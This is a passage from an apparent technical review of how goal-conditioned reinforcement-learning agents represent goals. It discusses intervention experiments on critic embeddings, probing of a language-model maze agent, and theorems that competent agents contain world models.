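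Recovery is also easy to pass, because ψ takes the goal as input. Any encoder that gives different goals different vectors will pass, including one that assigns each maze cell a list of random numbers, as Sakib and colleagues did. Distances decoded from those random numbers had a rank correlation of 0.004 with the true distances, yet the numbers identified the goal's cell perfectly.

Training a critic to predict values can produce an embedding that no longer identifies the goal. For example, the best one-entry factorization of the cycle gives every goal the same number, so the goals can't be told apart. On a line of whole numbers, an embedding that keeps only |s − g| leaves two possible goals, one on each side of s.

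### Redirecting the agent

*Representation in large language models* accepts fairly weak evidence of use, namely that the relevant behaviour gets worse or otherwise changes after the intervention. The direction-conditioned policies of Swaminathan and colleagues meet this standard, because reversing the direction vector nearly eliminated success. But damaging any input a policy relies on could have the same effect. An agent passes Redirection only if it goes where the new vector points.

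The best evidence for this comes from Bastankhah and colleagues, who left ψ(g) unchanged but gave a patch of states the goal's embedding and a room the opposite one. Their single-goal agent visited the patch and avoided the room. Changing the state embeddings is still a relevant test because ψ-similarity depends only on how the state and goal embeddings relate, so a patch with the goal's embedding looks like the goal.

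The tabular agent of Bastankhah and colleagues gives more direct evidence, because it has no separately trained actor. It chooses each action with a probability proportional to exp(score/τ), where τ controls how random the choice is. A new goal vector therefore changes its behaviour as soon as it changes the scores. When they gave the agent the sum of two goals' embeddings, it reached the two goals about equally often.

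*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes how an intervention can push a network's activations outside their natural range and activate pathways that normally play no role. The resulting behaviour can appear to confirm a false hypothesis, although some unnatural activations are harmless.

This objection applies to the forbidden room, because its ψ-similarity was fixed at −1, whereas that of visited states falls towards zero in ordinary training. The patch is less unusual because the encoder already produces the vector ψ(g), although a whole region would not normally share it. In both experiments the agent kept training with the alteration in place, so the networks had time to adapt. This makes an accidental reaction to a strange input less likely, but the experiments don't show how an agent would respond if the alteration were made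 after training.

For comparison, *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports interventions on the activations of a trained agent in Sokoban. The researchers used vectors from trained probes to make the agent form and carry out specific plans. Interventions on the agent's own route succeeded in 90% to 99% of attempts, depending on the layer, and those on a box's route in 56% to 81%. With vectors from untrained probes, the rates were 28% to 34% for the agent and 4% to 32% for the box. The untrained probes show how often an arbitrary disturbance would appear to work. The patch and room experiments have unaltered agents as a comparison, but no agents with a patch or room fixed at a random vector. Such a control would show how much of the effect depends on the embedding that the researchers chose. (The Sokoban result concerns plans, so it isn't evidence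 about goal embeddings.)

### Pursuing the wrong state

The single-goal agent comes closest to passing the Error test. It went to goal-like regions even when a shorter path led to the goal itself. Its embeddings misrepresented the goal's location, and its route followed the embeddings.

If the agent's real objective is ψ-similarity, this behaviour was not a mistake, because the agent went where similarity was high. Calling the embedding wrong assumes that it is supposed to represent the goal the researchers chose. Training provides some basis for this assumption. Once the agent reaches that goal, the contrastive loss raises similarity along the successful route, so the embeddings tend to shift toward representing the researchers' goal.

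The corrupted distances of Sakib and colleagues appear to fail this test because the errors stayed fixed throughout training. A given cell always had the same corrupted code, so the policy could learn what to do with that code, as it would with any other label. Success fell by only about six percentage points, even though large errors partly reversed the order of distant goals. An error can mislead the policy only if it is introduced after training, because the policy learns earlier errors as part of the code's meaning.

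Park and colleagues did add errors after training, by giving their agents noisy goals at evaluation. That is the right time to test for misrepresentation, but success rates don't show where the agents went when they failed. An agent that misrepresents its goal should reach the state that the noisy vector describes, while a confused agent could end up anywhere.

### Setting and keeping the goal

Researchers choose each agent's final goal, and the usual actor receives it again at every step along with the current state. These actors have no memory, so if the goal input changed halfway through an episode, nothing inside the network would keep the old goal active. This also applies to the single-goal agent, whose actor still takes the goal as an input.

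Some of the agents, including HIQL, DCP and C-Slerp, set intermediate goals by producing a vector that directs what they do next. They meet the Ownership criterion for these subgoals, but the subgoals always serve a goal from outside the agent.

Ownership matters less than the other tests for deciding whether ψ(g) represents anything. If a vector identifies a state and steers the agent towards it, the vector's origin doesn't change what it stands for. Ownership does matter for the stronger claim that the agent has a goal of its own, which these experiments don't support.

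### Why the two interventions don't conflict

The evidence that the embeddings represent goals is that altering them changed where the single-goal agent went, in the direction predicted by the altered embeddings' similarity to ψ(g). But random codes worked as well as learned ones in the large ant maze, and the goal came from outside the agent. Sakib and colleagues conclude that what their agents take from the goal "is little more than its identity".

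The cycle shows how both results can hold. If goals A, B and C have the arbitrary codes (1, 1, 0), (0, 1, 1) and (1, 0, 1), a state encoder trained with these codes can still produce the right values. For state A, the encoder must output φ(A) = (0.375, 0.625, −0.125), whose inner products with the three codes are 1, 0.5 and 0.25, as in the value table. Suitable vectors also exist for states B and C. This works for any three codes as long as none is a weighted sum of the others.

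If we keep the state encoder that went with one-hot labels, φ(A) = (1, 0.5, 0.25), and swap in the arbitrary codes without retraining, the values at A become 1.5, 0.75 and 1.25. The critic now rates C as easier to reach than B, although C is twice as far from A. An arbitrary goal code is harmless if the rest of the network is trained with it, but changing the code afterwards without retraining gives the wrong values.

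Sakib and colleagues trained their policy with the random codes from the start, so it needed only an input that differed from goal to goal. Bastankhah and colleagues' actor learned from the critic's scores, so the altered relations between states and goal necessarily affected what it learned.

The two experiments don't conflict, because they didn't make the same change to the same part of an agent. A direct comparison would fix random goal vectors inside a contrastive critic, with no later layers to transform them, and train the state encoder to fit them. The cycle suggests that this could work for familiar goals if the vectors have enough entries. With short vectors or new goals, the critic would need similar goals to have similar vectors, which random vectors don't provide.

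The critic's goal embedding is also separate from whatever the policy computes. In most of the contrastive and quasimetric agents, the actor receives the goal state itself, so deleting the critic after training wouldn't change their actions. If such an actor represents the goal, it does so in its own hidden layers. The experiments on ψ-similarity examined the critic, and they show that its geometry shaped what the actor learned, but not that the actor contains a copy of that geometry.

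A policy that receives ψ(g) as input, as in dual goal representations, can still turn it into something quite different in later layers, so the policy's own representation may not have the properties of ψ(g). The 2015 design is one of the few discussed here in which ψ(g) contributes to the decision without another learned network in between, because an agent can choose actions directly from the factorized values.

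### The form and the meaning of a goal

Abel and Ho offer two terms for this difference, syntax and semantics, which they borrow from linguistics. Two sentences can differ in form but describe the same event. A goal's syntax is the form in which an agent encodes it. In their main example, its semantics is a preference ordering over policies, which ranks ways of behaving by how well they serve the goal.

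The two exact factorizations of the cycle produce identical scores, so they differ only in syntax. Random codes and exact distances may also be different forms of the same goal. To establish this, researchers would have to compare how the agents rank their options or what they do from the same states. Equal success rates aren't enough, because two policies can succeed equally often while failing on different goals or taking different routes.

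Embeddings that encode the same goals can still differ in how easy they are to learn from, combine or extend to new cases. For example, a policy trained on individual random codes may not behave usefully when given the sum of two.

The sum of two learned goal embeddings can be meaningful, but its meaning depends on the critic. Suppose one action leads to goal X with occupancy 0.5 and to goal Y with occupancy 0.01, while another leads to each with occupancy 0.2. If inner products equal occupancies, adding ψ(X) and ψ(Y) ranks actions by their total occupancy across the two goals, so the first action ranks higher (0.51 versus 0.40). If inner products equal contrastive scores, the sum adds logarithms and so ranks actions by the product of their occupancies. The second action then ranks higher (0.04 versus 0.005), because the product favors something closer to keeping both goals within reach.

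Abel and Ho also warn that combining behaviours is not the same as combining goals. In their example, a rat wants a large cheese and a small one in one situation, and the same large cheese and a different small one in another. Averaging its best routes for the two situations may take it straight to the large cheese, past both small ones, while the best route for all three cheeses collects each in turn. A contrastive critic is vulnerable to a similar mistake because φ(s,a) describes the policy in the data, and adding two goal embeddings together doesn't change φ(s,a) to describe an agent pursuing both goals. The forward-backward representation avoids this in principle because its state encoder takes the combined vector as an input and learns to predict the future under a policy made for that vector.

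Another of their examples is reward shaping, which adds intermediate rewards to help an agent learn. A classic result is that these rewards are guaranteed to preserve the best behaviour only if they have the form γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), where Φ assigns a number to each state. The agent then gains by moving to a state with higher Φ and loses by moving back, and the intermediate values of Φ cancel over a whole trip. ψ-similarity doesn't have this form and can reward an agent for staying where it is. It is therefore a different objective from "reach g", even though it comes from training on that goal.

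Abel and Ho regard the ability to combine goals with new knowledge as perhaps the hallmark of goal-directed behaviour. Psychologists test for this ability by, for example, moving the water in a maze. If a rat soon stops going to the old location, its behaviour was probably goal-directed rather than habitual. A factorized critic adapts easily to a new destination, because a new ψ(g) immediately gives every state a new score. It adapts less easily to a change in the maze. If a wall closes a corridor, φ(s,a) still describes futures that pass through the corridor, and the scores don't change until the critic gets new experience. The critic can combine a goal with what it learned in training, but it has no separate way to add a new fact.

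### Probing a language model agent

Researchers know where to find the goal embedding in a factorized critic because they designed the network to have one. A language model has no vector labelled as the goal, so Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) combined tests of behaviour with probes of internal activations in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*. Their agent was GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight language model from OpenAI, which received a text map of a grid and moved towards a goal square one step at a time.

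The agent made more mistakes in larger grids and in grids with more walls. Rotating or reflecting the grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference. But in a maze with a key and no door, the agent picked up the useless key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its suboptimal moves went towards the key. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model associates keys with progress in games. This is a little like the patch of goal-like states, except that nobody designed the attraction. The model may also have brought something like a goal of its own to the task.

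To recover the model's representation of the grid, they trained a probe to predict a cell's contents from the activations and the cell's coordinates. It was right for about 70% of cells. A linear probe did much worse (39% against 76% in one grid size), so much of the information can't be decoded linearly. The probe's predicted goal position was on average less than two cells from the true one.

They then asked whether the agent's mistakes made sense on the map the probe had decoded. The last column of the table shows what share of the agent's wrong moves on the true grid would have been right on the decoded one.

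| Wall density | Moves right on the true grid | Moves right on the decoded grid | Wrong moves that fit the decoded grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 94.5 | 89.1 | 88.4 |
| 0.4 | 88.9 | 90.0 | 82.4 |
| 0.6 | 87.3 | 80.3 | 49.6 |
| 0.8 | 84.4 | 75.4 | 47.8 |
| 1.0 | 66.6 | 65.8 | 37.4 |

This is a useful version of the Error test because it distinguishes an agent that pursues the goal with a bad map from one that isn't pursuing the goal. The results are harder to interpret. At most densities, the true grid predicted the agent's moves better than the decoded grid, which Arghal and colleagues attribute partly to reducing a blurred map to a single location each for the agent and the goal. The last column should also be compared with a chance level. In an open grid, two of the four moves often lead towards the goal, so a move that is wrong on one map can easily be right on another by chance.

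The causal evidence is weaker still. Arghal and colleagues replaced activations with those from a grid in which the agent or the goal was somewhere else. This changed the model's action only when they replaced activations in all layers at once, either at the positions that encode the grid or just before the action. Replacing them in all layers at the grid positions is close to giving the model a different grid. Changing single layers at the positions where the probes worked had no effect. Recovery therefore succeeded where Redirection failed, which is a good reason not to assume that the network uses a goal just because a probe can read it.

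For factorized agents, the study is useful mainly for its method. Researchers could find the state with the highest value for ψ(g), compute the best route to it, and check whether the agent's mistakes lead there. The results don't transfer to these agents because a language model's activations and a critic's goal embedding come from different training and play different roles.

### World models in competent agents

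Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove that a sufficiently competent goal-conditioned agent must encode a model of its environment. Their goals can be sequences of subgoals, and the depth n is the number of subgoals. Suppose that, for every goal up to depth n, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. Its policy then determines the probability P of any transition, with an error of at most

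√[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))].

The proof gives the agent a choice. Suppose an action opens a door with an unknown probability. The agent succeeds if it moves left first and the door then opens at most k times in 100 tries, or if it moves right first and the door opens more than k times. A good agent's first move shows which outcome is more likely. If it switches from right to left at around k = 30, the door opens about 30% of the time. For P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the formula gives an error of at most 0.075 at depth 101, but at depth 2 the bound is 0.75, which is too loose to exclude any probability.

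The theorem gives no useful limit for goals of depth 1, such as "reach state g". It assumes a finite environment in which every state is reachable from every other, and it sets no deadline for reaching a state. An agent that moves at random will therefore reach any goal state eventually, with probability 1, so success on these goals alone doesn't show that an agent has learned anything. The agents in the seven cases have to reach their goals within a limited time, which does require knowledge of the environment, but the theorem doesn't measure that knowledge.

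Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extends the result to agents that act partly at random (if δ is below 1/2) and to environments that the agent can't fully observe. In the extreme case, where all states look the same, the best policy chooses its first action correctly and then moves at random. Cifuentes notes that such an agent can achieve a goal without knowing it, and cautions that the result might fail if speed mattered, as it does for agents that discount future rewards.

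A perfect factorized critic contains a world model for a simpler reason. In the cycle with γ = 0.5, an agent leaving A has occupancies of 4/7 for B, 2/7 for C and 1/7 for A, counting from the next step. An agent at B has the same occupancies counting from the present step, so A must lead to B. In any finite environment, the same comparison recovers every transition probability, given the exact occupancies and the policy that produces them. The world model is spread over both φ and ψ, and errors in a critic with short embeddings would make the model less accurate.

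Neither argument shows that ψ(g) represents a goal. Richens and colleagues contrast their theorem with planning, which derives a policy from a model and a goal, and with inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a goal from a policy and a model. Their theorem derives the model from a policy and a goal, so it takes the goal as given. They also say the theorem proves only that the policy encodes a model, not that the agent uses it to plan.
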